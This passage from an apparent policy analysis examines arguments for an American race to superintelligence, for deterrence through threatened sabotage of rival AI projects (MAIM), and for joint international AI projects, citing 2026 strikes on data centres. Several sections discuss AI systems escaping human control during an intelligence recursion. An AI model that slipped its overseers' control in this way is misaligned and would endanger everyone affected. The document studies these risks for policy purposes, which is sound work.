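Chinese firms could already make 7-nanometre chips, the generation Nvidia used for its A100. Huawei's 7-nanometre chip gave a half to a third as much performance per dollar, but he thought China could afford this because manufacturing accounts for less than 20% of the price of an Nvidia chip. He expected electricity to limit the largest clusters more than chip supply would. A trillion-dollar cluster would need about 100 gigawatts, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. The American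 lead in algorithms might be as useful as a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger, but he considered American companies' security so poor that spies could steal the methods or the trained models themselves.

The building has not gone as he feared. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion, though Bank of America put the Chinese figure as high as $98 billion. Of the 2025 training runs the paper lists, the largest American one used about 33 times as much compute as the largest Chinese one.

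Chinese models have nevertheless come close to American ones in performance, partly through copying. A joint report on Chinese AI models from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of their apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that China can stay in contention, but it weakens the case for his remedy, because each American advance also gives Chinese developers something better to copy. Katzke and Futerman argue that if rivals can steal from a national project, they will keep pace with it, and if they cannot, they will have a stronger reason to stop it by force.

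China may not want to race, even if it can. Luong describes a Chinese strategy of winning through wide adoption and steady improvement, with cheap open models in factories, logistics and robotics. The Chinese phrase usually translated as "artificial general intelligence" refers to broadly capable systems, not necessarily ones that match the human mind. *China is running multiple AI races*, an article from the Washington think tank Brookings, similarly describes developers pursuing other kinds of progress because of industry constraints and Beijing's priorities. Rendall and colleagues add that China shows neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and does not talk in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They warn that American talk of a race may persuade China to start one.

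None of this proves that China would stay out of a race if it had the chips. Luong leaves open whether China's strategy is a preference or an adaptation to export controls, and a government short of compute might behave the same way in either case. In Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken, a member of the Commission, said the United States should assume that China could surprise it at any time and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. This is sensible advice about monitoring China and protecting secrets. But as a reason to race, it accounts only for the harm of wrongly trusting China and leaves out the harm of provoking a race that would not otherwise have happened.

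### Premise 3: an authoritarian victory

Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who might refuse orders or rebel. Aschenbrenner argues that a dictator with superintelligence would not need them, because robots would obey perfectly and AI systems could watch every citizen for dissent. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely. He says he does not know what the Chinese leadership intends, so he relies on its record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and pervasive censorship. He favors democracy because he thinks nobody knows the right values and a free society is better at finding and correcting its mistakes.

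The risk that a race can justify depends partly on how much worse a Chinese victory would be than an American one. Katzke and Futerman suppose that American leaders see a 10% chance that building superintelligence ends in loss of control, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider subjection to China as bad as extinction, racing carries half the risk of waiting, and they will race. Arthur Compton, in contrast, thought when considering the first nuclear test that it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. A leader who agreed with him would need much stronger evidence about China before choosing to race.

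Katzke and Futerman agree that an American-led world would be better than one led by China or Russia, as long as the United States remained a liberal democracy, but they doubt that it would. If superintelligence gave its owner complete dominance over other states, it would give the few people who controlled it the same dominance over their own country. A company, a project leader or part of the security establishment could then stage a coup. Rendall and colleagues also suggest that dictators could emerge inside the United States.

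Aschenbrenner relies on American institutions to prevent this. He notes that the armed forces could already seize power, but that laws, courts and officers who would refuse illegal orders have held them back for more than two centuries. Yet he fears a Chinese superintelligence because machines would replace the people who might refuse orders, and that would weaken the American safeguards too. His answer would therefore work only if developers built systems that put the constitution above their operators' instructions. Katzke and Futerman think building such systems requires work in systems design, political philosophy and applied ethics as well as technical research, and that a secret race might leave too little time for it.

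The political debate has been cruder. *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that senior American lawmakers cast the United States as a superhero and China as a supervillain. That description omits the danger that the winner's own government might change.

### Premise 4: a lead long enough for safety

Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a large enough lead could slow down when it needed to. In the middle of an intelligence explosion, developers might need to delay the next system by six months, or to give a large share of their compute to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. A country two years ahead would have time to do this, but one only two months ahead would have no margin, and fear of China would push it through the explosion at full speed. A single project would also prevent one American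 company from rushing ahead while the others paused. Later proposals to slow down while ahead rely on the same idea. How much a two-year lead would help depends on how fast AI is improving at the time.

The premise is plausible on its own but fits badly with the others. Katzke and Futerman argue that nobody gains a decisive advantage unless AI improves extremely quickly, since rivals would catch up with or disrupt a slower effort. They think humans are also most likely to lose control during rapid improvement, because methods that work on one generation of AI may fail on a far more capable one, and there would be very little time to develop replacements. Aschenbrenner expects a similar speed and sees it as the reason to build a lead beforehand. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a two-year lead would add less safety in the world he describes than in a slower one where nobody needed to race.

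The United States also has to keep its lead long enough to use it. Katzke and Futerman think a race avoids a serious risk of war only if the rival does not understand what superintelligence would mean, does not know how close the project is, or expects a good chance of winning. A rival that did not understand would not be racing, which contradicts premise 2. Hiding the project would be very hard, because other states could observe its construction sites, energy use and supply chains. And a rival that expected a good chance of winning would have to be close behind, so the United States would not have its two-year lead.

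Rendall and colleagues are less sure that an attack would follow, because officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and neither country would lightly go to war with a nuclear power over activity that looked harmless. They still think a state that saw a rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves might accept the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Advocates of deterrence hope to rely on sabotage that stops short of war.

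Aschenbrenner expects that the incentives for first strikes "will be tremendous". The deal he proposes with China is meant to reduce them by giving rivals who know they will lose a better option than a last attempt at sabotage. But the United States would offer the deal only once its victory was clear, and rivals would have most reason to attack before then. They would also have to trust a promise of non-interference from a state that, if premise 1 is true, could break it without fear.

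Even a country with a secure lead might not use it to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumes Washington would want a safety regime. In October 2026, they judged that the Trump administration had announced a policy of global AI dominance but shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They call loss of control the third risk of a race, besides defeat and war, and warn that the least careful competitor may win.

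### Premise 5: treaties and breakout

Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He bases this on a comparison with nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to large cuts but kept thousands of warheads each. The arrangement was stable because neither a side that secretly built more nor a small state that built its first few bombs could have overturned the balance.

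Cutting nuclear arsenals to very low numbers would be destabilising. If no country had nuclear weapons, one that secretly built a few would have overwhelming power. Rapid technological change is also destabilising, and Aschenbrenner cites research on the arms limits agreed after the First World War, including the Washington Naval Treaty, as evidence that disarmament in such conditions can make matters worse. He thinks AI would be similarly unstable. If a few months' lead is decisive, each side will be tempted to start a crash programme and will fear that the other already has.

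Katzke and Futerman accept that the temptation exists but deny that states have to give in to it. In the game they use, two states each choose whether to hold back or race, with these payoffs:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

Each state does better by matching its rival's choice to race or hold back, a situation game theorists call a trust dilemma. If p is the probability that the other state holds back, then holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above one in nine. Restraint could be rational even if inspectors were not certain that the other side was complying and missed a good deal of cheating.

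The result depends on the value assigned to winning a race alone. Katzke and Futerman give that outcome only 2 because they expect it to bring a high risk of war, loss of control and the end of democracy. If it were worth 9, holding back would be better only when p was above one half. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the other side did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner's third and fourth premises are reasons to value an American victory highly, so the two sides disagree more about this payoff than about the logic. The value of a victory is also harder to estimate than how well inspectors could detect cheating.

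Breakout also depends on secrecy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be hard to hide as long as it needs the largest data centres, but they acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could change this. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run developers will be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. In the meantime, they recommend sharing methods for keeping AI under control, a form of cooperation that breakout cannot undo. No state gains when a rival loses control of its AI, and during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

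*Against Aschenbrenner* argues more broadly that Aschenbrenner never properly considers a pause and is too pessimistic about international collaboration. This is a fair criticism of his text, since he dismisses treaties in a few paragraphs and a footnote. But his distinction between stable and unstable agreements is serious, and anyone who proposes a halt has to explain why it would be stable.

### Premise 6: a government project

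In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner gives three main reasons why private companies should not build superintelligence. They could not withstand a determined effort by Chinese intelligence without government vetting, secure facilities and physical protection of the data centres. They have no legitimate chain of command for such a powerful weapon, and he thinks a chief executive who controlled one could overthrow the government. Commercial competition would also push them to hurry past safety problems. He expects ordinary regulation to be too slow when the situation might change every week.

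The project could proceed without nationalisation, through contracts like the Defense Department's with Boeing or a joint venture in which AI and cloud companies "voluntarily" merged. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would fund the work and the Senate would confirm the key officials, whereas most of Congress knew nothing about the Manhattan Project. Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies would contribute people and industry. After the most dangerous period, private companies could develop civilian uses.

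Security measures have drawbacks that weaken the case. Katzke and Futerman note that heavy surveillance could put off talented researchers, and that gathering the work in one place gives an enemy a single target. Even the Manhattan Project lost important secrets to the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident that a government project would be competent, but thinks it would be better than trusting start-ups. He may be right, but that is not a reason to race, since someone who rejected the other five premises could still want governments to control superintelligence.

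He also says twice that his main claim about the project is descriptive. He predicts that the government will take over whether or not people like it, and one of his headings reads "The Project is inevitable; whether it's good is not". Yet he calls the project "the only sane" option, and *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reasonably concludes that he both expects a new Manhattan Project and calls for one. He connects the two by arguing that if the government is bound to step in, it should do so early, before spies have taken the secrets. That argument depends on his prediction, so if a government takeover is avoidable, people have to judge the project on its merits.

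### The Commission's recommendation and US policy since

Five months after the essay, on 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission put the idea to Congress in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members had voted to approve. The first of its 32 recommendations was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission asked for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the Secretary of Defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that lets government orders go ahead of others. The report defined AGI as a system that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence than most definitions of AGI are.

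The commission's proposal was less detailed than Aschenbrenner's. Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, noted that it gave no specific investment strategies. When Axios asked how the commissioners had accounted for the danger of humans losing control, Kuiken replied, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He added that there were risks the country would have to confront. His first answer was about which government should have the technology, but the question was whether any government could control it.

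Congress has not created the programme. Some observers saw Stargate, a private data-centre venture centred on Texas, as a substitute. The New Atlantis compared Stargate's planned spending of roughly $100 billion a year with the peak cost of the Manhattan Project, which took a similar share of national income at the time. But Stargate has neither the single chain of command nor the state-run security that Aschenbrenner wanted, and the country's leading AI companies still compete with one another.

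The US government has adopted the language of a race more readily than it has built the institutions for one. The White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and promised to remove regulatory barriers, and in September 2026 President Trump still insisted that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Meanwhile, his administration repeatedly loosened export controls and allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that accepted all six premises would be unlikely to let its only serious rival buy powerful AI chips. Rendall and colleagues take the looser controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

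The Commission's emphasis has broadened. In August 2026 Kuiken, by then its vice-chair, said its most important recommendation was a national strategy for data, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026). China's factories and robots produce data that American companies cannot collect from the internet, and the Commission had come to see this as a possible Chinese advantage. This concern is about using AI throughout an economy, so it fits Ding's account of national power better than Aschenbrenner's. Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and the national project to be under way by 2028 at the latest, so his prediction could still come true.

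## The argument for deterrence through threatened sabotage

Aschenbrenner's plan works only if rivals fail to stop the American project before it finishes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals would try to stop it and could probably succeed. Their proposal for deterrence depends on every state expecting this. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

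### Why a state would attack a rival's project

A state close to superintelligence would threaten the survival of other powers whether or not it kept control of the AI. If it kept control, it could design weapons that no other state could resist, and perhaps even find a way around nuclear deterrence. If it lost control, the AI would endanger other countries as much as its makers. Other powers therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before anyone knows which will happen. A government could be as hopeful about control as Aschenbrenner or as pessimistic as Bensinger and still want to stop a rival.

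A promise of good behaviour would not remove the motive for sabotage. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see the clearest reason to intervene in an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research carried out entirely by AI systems. It could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and it is also a likely way to lose control. They warn that a racing government might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Even a 10% risk would be more than 30,000 times the limit of three in a million that Compton set for the risk of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere. The comparison concerns how much risk people should tolerate, since nobody can yet calculate the chance of losing control of an AI system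 the way physicists could calculate the risk from the bomb.

A worried state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, and only later to physical attacks on data centres or hostilities outside AI. Escalating gradually gives the rival several chances to back down. The threat also requires a target within reach, which currently exists because frontier AI depends on huge, expensive data centres that developers cannot easily hide.

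Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think governments would have to work to keep this standoff stable. They want governments to tell one another which projects they would attack and how they would respond at each stage, and to separate those projects clearly from ordinary AI services. They also want companies to build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people and be less likely to start a war. Inspections would reduce the reliance on spies. AI systems could carry out some of the inspections and report whether a site kept the rules without revealing its secrets.

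### The strategies they reject

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose a hands-off approach, in which governments would let companies race with no limits on developers, chips or models. They argue that it would spread dangerous abilities to terrorists and leave nothing to stop a company from starting a recursion. Their strategy therefore combines deterrence between states, controls that keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and investment in economic competitiveness.

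A voluntary moratorium asks developers to stop when their models reach some dangerous ability, such as skilled hacking. *Superintelligence Strategy* objects that militaries want such abilities, and that without inspections each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too. The second objection is weaker against a treaty with inspectors, like the one Scher and colleagues propose.

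The paper's main example of a monopoly is the Manhattan Project-style programme that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended. Satellites could see the site, enemies could attack it, and China would have strong reason to act before the project finished. The paper also mentions an international consortium, but notes that policymakers have shown less interest in it.

Aschenbrenner sees the same incentive to strike first, but he treats it as one more reason for the United States to get far ahead and guard its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang draw the opposite conclusion, because they think pulling ahead would provoke the attack.

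The two plans also require opposite policies on security. Aschenbrenner wants secure sites that Chinese spies cannot penetrate. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that people who favour MAIM should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into a project and disrupt it without bombing it. Better defences protect an American project if China is unwilling to use force, but may push China from hacking towards missile strikes if it is willing.

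### Three claims and two conclusions

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, broke the argument into three claims and estimated the probability of each. For simplicity, he treated the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He thinks Russia might have more reason to attack, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

| Claim | Odds | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
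|---|---|---|---|
| China will expect to be almost powerless if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% | Automated AI research could turn a small lead into a decisive one | Even an early superintelligence might not be able to neutralise China's nuclear weapons |
| If so, China will sabotage American AI and delay it by at least six months | About 60% | China cannot trust the United States to respect its sovereignty afterwards | China may fear retaliation, or hope to copy American models and catch up |
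| If both hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | Americans want to avoid nuclear war more than they want dominance | Hawks may see negotiation as weakness, or the project may survive the attacks |

Delaney multiplies these odds to get about a 25% chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. His definitions imply a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6), because the second claim already includes a six-month delay. The 25% figure is the chance that the United States also backs down. Neither figure includes the case in which the threat alone keeps Washington from racing and China never attacks.

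He then separates two conclusions that critics had confused. The descriptive one is that threats or attacks will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. Someone could accept this forecast and still think the outcome terrible. The normative one is that people should try to bring about what he considers the safest likely path, in which the United States and China increase their abilities slowly together under a continuing threat of sabotage.

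Delaney compares a sabotage campaign that ends in nuclear war, one that ends in a negotiated slowdown, and an American race that China does not interrupt. Which policy is better depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help researchers make AI safe, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one the United States dominated. If safety is almost impossible without a long pause, some attacks on data centres could be worth the risk. If sabotage is likely to bring on a nuclear winter, avoiding that matters most.

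The forecast depends on an intelligence explosion of moderate speed. If AI improved too quickly, China would not notice in time to attack. If it improved slowly, China could keep up by copying and would have no reason to attack. Delaney thinks an explosion lasting months to years would probably give China both the motive and the time.

### Red lines and visibility

Deterrence is easier when both sides can recognise a violation. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft treaty, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds MAIM weakest on those that concern red lines. A good red line has to be crossed to reach the forbidden outcome, and rivals must be able to see when it is crossed.

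Fully automated AI research is a very late place to draw such a line, because the systems that could do it would already exist by then. A state could also approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. AI already does a growing share of the coding at AI companies, and there will be no single day when people stop directing the research.

Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training with new methods and tools. A foreign government would have to judge all this through espionage. Jason Ross Arnold likewise argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the MAIM paper acknowledges.

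Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected the threat of sabotage to help states demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it could detect only through the inspections it is demanding. The state could threaten something else the rival values, but this would look like blackmail, and the rival would have good reason to resist.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to find out how destructive the attack would have to be. They add that, under most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond, and that a minor act of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone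 too far.

The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing. Everyone can see a blackout, so only the response is uncertain, whereas with automated research a government might be unsure whether anything had happened that called for a response. The point about time is stronger, but it rests on an estimate of how fast AI would improve, and Abecassis thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks.

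His remedy is to draw the line much earlier, around advanced chip factories or the data centres where developers concentrate their compute. Rivals could monitor these more easily, but some benefits of AI would arrive later. Deterrence would then become a way of enforcing a halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made a similar proposal in TIME in 2023, writing that countries in a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

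### Whether sabotage would deter a determined state

Strategists distinguish between denial, which convinces a state that its attempt will fail, and punishment, which threatens harm that would outweigh the gains even if the attempt succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on denial, and Abecassis doubts that sabotage can achieve it. Developers can restore a saved version of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China sabotage each other's AI projects, and both projects slow down but continue.

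Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the policy institute RAND raised a related problem in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its programme loses about as much as it would to sabotage, so it may decide that it has little to lose by continuing.

Whether denial deters a government depends on the value G it puts on reaching superintelligence first, the cost C of trying, and the chance q that its project survives sabotage. Trying is worth qG − C on average and giving up is worth nothing, so denial deters only if q is below C/G. A government that valued being first at a hundred times the cost of the project would give up only if sabotage had more than a 99% chance of success.

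If rivals can also impose a penalty L beyond the lost project, the threshold rises to (C + L)/G. This is one way to explain why Abecassis expects MAIM to need threats against non-AI targets, which are more likely to escalate. The risk of losing control lowers G. A government that expects superintelligence to escape its control has little to gain from winning, so even a weak threat might deter it. The threat therefore works best on governments that already fear superintelligence, which need deterring least.

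Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods, especially an intelligence recursion, could push the state towards safer ones. The state would also have to spend money and time on defences, which would slow its research. If it ignored every warning and refused to negotiate, other states would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja don't define those steps, but the most obvious one is a larger attack. That would turn deterrence by denial into the more dangerous kind that Abecassis describes.

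### Escalation and the nuclear comparison

Peter Wildeford, in a critique with Delaney, objected that MAIM lacks features that make nuclear deterrence work, because retaliation would be less reliable and a victim might not know who had sabotaged its project. They also questioned whether either country could gain a decisive lead, since China and the United States are probably only months apart. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* presents the idea that superintelligence leads to world domination as MAIM's first claim, so this doubt challenges a basic premise of the theory.

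Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM works through pre-emption and does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The correction is fair, although Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. But because MAIM requires states to be ready to strike first, which nuclear deterrence discourages, a false alarm is more likely to lead to an attack.

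The RAND researchers worried that poor intelligence could lead states to attack too early, and called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They accept that poor visibility could lead to premature attacks, and that Russia might even prefer a preventive war, but they regard these as dangers of any race to superintelligence. In their view, MAIM at least adds warnings and inspections.

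This reply works if the alternative is an unrestrained race. Two of the RAND researchers have since proposed other alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurances between the two powers and greater resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient, so that rivals gain less from attacking it and American progress can continue. Their proposal addresses the fear that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. States would have much less reason to sabotage the leader if they could survive coming second. Otherwise, resilience would help only until the leader became strong enough to overcome it.

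### Attacks on data centres in 2026

States attacked data centres in two wars in 2026. In March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. In October, Ukraine struck five Russian data centres in eleven days, according to Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026). Three belonged to the technology company Yandex and one to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The fifth served the social network VKontakte. Russia had recently attacked data centres in Ukraine.

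KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report, quotes a Sberbank executive who confirmed the attack on the bank's site. Russian state media had said in 2024 that the site would house the country's biggest supercomputer, due to start work in 2027. The executive also said all Sberbank's services were working normally.

These attacks support MAIM's claim that data centres are vulnerable. The facilities are large, fixed and hard to defend, and relatively cheap weapons caused damage that could take months or years to repair. Amazon said in September that it could not restore the data and services held only at two of its damaged sites.

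The effect on AI development is less certain. The Yandex sites housed all three of the company's supercomputers, but neither Yandex nor Sberbank has said whether the strikes damaged any. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin expects Russia to fall further behind, partly because it cannot easily replace its American chips. He expects little effect on the global AI race, in which Russia was already far behind. Most of the affected Amazon customers moved their work to other regions, so a country with spare capacity may recover much faster than Russia.

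The attacks by Russia and Ukraine on each other's data centres are weak evidence about deterrence. The two countries had been at war for more than four years, and Ukraine described its strikes as a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data sites. Neither country was close to superintelligence. A Chinese attack on American data centres in peacetime would start a conflict with another nuclear power, a risk that Ukraine did not have to weigh because Russia had already invaded. Fear of losing their own data centres did not stop Russia and Ukraine from attacking each other's.

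The strikes also showed how hard it would be to separate dangerous AI projects from ordinary services. Two of the Yandex sites handled both AI and everyday cloud computing, and the attacks disrupted payments, navigation and ride-hailing across Russia. Some courts reportedly postponed hearings. The Sberbank site draws electricity from a nearby nuclear power station, and although nobody reported damage to the station, an attack there carries risks that an attack on a remote site would not.

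### Slow development under joint supervision

Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a way to hold off a dangerous race for some years, until states could move to a more stable system of verification. They doubt that governments would build such a system without a strong reason, and expect the threat of sabotage to provide one. States that could see and disrupt one another's projects would have the means to enforce an agreement and an incentive to make one.

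Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang still want superintelligence to arrive eventually. They envisage several states jointly supervising a slow intelligence recursion, accepting very little risk and negotiating how to share the benefits. Delaney thinks such an arrangement could last for years or decades only with sound verification, because a state that doubted its rivals' compliance would be tempted to break out first.

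## The argument for a joint international project

Other writers propose starting with a joint project, without years of threats first. They often call it a "CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954 because none of them could afford large accelerators alone.

Some advocates argue that if the price of a leading training run more than doubles every year, a country the size of France or Canada can stay near the frontier only by sharing the cost with others. Other advocates are more concerned about danger. They argue that if AI may soon surpass human ability, and rivalry pushes developers to cut corners, merging the rivals removes the reason to hurry. A project meant to share costs can leave out the United States and China, but one meant to end a race would achieve little without them.

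### Proposals that share the name

The London policy institute Chatham House has weighed the case for a laboratory that would study AI safety and might build no frontier models. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wants a European competitor to the American companies. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* (Reddel and Pataki) sets out how large that competitor should be, and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes its institutional design. The Oxford blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues is a plan for a partnership of mid-sized economies.

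In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, describes a coalition of companies and states that starts small and grows until it leads the field. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single body with the exclusive right to build advanced AI. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, also aims at a monopoly but gives the United States most of the control. Its model is Intelsat, the international organisation that owned the first global satellite network. Forethought argued in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that a commercial precedent fits better than CERN or the Manhattan Project because AGI would have mainly commercial uses.

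| Proposal | Members | Size | Purpose | Who controls the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety laboratory (Chatham House) | Willing states, as at CERN | Its own data centres; no figure | Safety research and tests of companies' models | Member states run the laboratory; companies keep their models |
| European competitor (Petropoulos and colleagues) | EU and EEA states, the UK, Switzerland, Canada | €30–35 billion over three years | Trustworthy general-purpose AI and a stronger European economy | A board of member governments, with votes partly weighted by investment |
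| Middle-power partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) | Mid-sized economies, without the US or China | Tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure | Frontier models that no foreign government can cut off | The members, probably through shared licences |
| Growing coalition (Brundage) | The US and some allies first, eventually all countries | Small at first, later the world's leading project | Civilian AI far beyond human level | Many governments and the public, with wide approval for the riskiest decisions |
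| Exclusive body (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Every state that signs a treaty | All training runs above 10^24 FLOP | Safe advanced AI, with a ban on building it elsewhere | A treaty organisation that shares the benefits among signatories |
| US-led monopoly (Forethought) | Nine founding countries, with others able to buy in | Training runs perhaps 3 to 10 times larger than otherwise | AGI and then superintelligence, with time to slow down | The US on most questions; a two-thirds majority on major ones |

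### Pooling enough compute

Beyond the projection, these proposals first assume that the members can gather enough chips. In September 2024 Reddel and Pataki estimated that Europe would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, on no more than five linked campuses, to compete with the leading companies by 2026. Each superchip contains two AI processors, and each processor does roughly the work of 2.5 of the older H100s, so the total would equal about a million H100s. That is close to the 1.08 million that Abecassis and colleagues counted in the whole United States a year later, though their count covers only known clusters.

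This would have put Europe near the front by late 2026, but not at it. A million H100s running at a third of their peak speed could perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP a month, enough for some 40 training runs the size of GPT-4. Lee estimates for Epoch AI that the largest single data centre could do a little over 20 such runs a month in 2025, and expects 225 by the end of 2027. Steady growth between those dates would give nearly 70 at the end of 2026. On this rough estimate, the five European campuses together would have about 60% of the capacity of the largest site.

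Money is a tighter limit than the chip count suggests. CFG's budget comes to about €11 billion a year, roughly 4% of the $300 billion or more that Abecassis and colleagues expected American companies to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025. Abecassis and colleagues project that the hardware for the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. CFG sets aside about €25 billion for data centres, so Europe could buy one such cluster, but not its successor a year or two later. They also note Aschenbrenner's forecast of clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028. If he is right, CFG's budget could not buy a cluster near the frontier. A steeper projection therefore gives middle powers a stronger reason to pool their money, but makes it less likely that the pooled money will be enough.

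Supporters reply that the biggest spender won't necessarily win. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came fairly close to the leading models while spending less, and a public project could bet on methods that depend less on scale. Abecassis and colleagues add that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This number includes people who left for American companies, so it counts the researchers the partnership could try to recruit, not those who would join.

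Europe's own efforts have been smaller and less concentrated. In July 2026 the European Commission offered €10 billion towards seven "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*), and hoped to attract another €20 billion from investors. According to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026), only about €1 billion of this was committed, and the chips would still be American. The seven sites might together hold more processors than Reddel and Pataki asked for. But separate consortia will run them on what the tender calls a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model" (Open Future, 2026, *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories*), so nobody could simply order them to train one model together.

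Some countries are pooling resources. Canada is joining the EU's supercomputer network, according to TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026). European countries have also agreed to set up a joint frontier-model laboratory, the European Future AI Lab, which should open in the second quarter of 2027. Its initial funding of just over €1 billion, reported in Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, is about a thirtieth of what CFG wanted. In *The European Commission is playing with words* (Science|Business), Holger Hoos, a co-author of the Oxford blueprint, and Morten Irgens had already complained that the Commission's initiatives fell far short of a CERN for AI.

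### Bringing in rivals

The European competitor and the middle-power partnership don't need the United States or China to join, so they cannot end a race between the two, and they would add another competitor to it. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible competitor would push others to behave better in order to attract researchers, and that its members would carry more weight in negotiations. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes the more modest claim that middle powers acting together can preserve a meaningful degree of choice between the two leaders. That seems achievable, but it would benefit the middle powers and do little about the danger.

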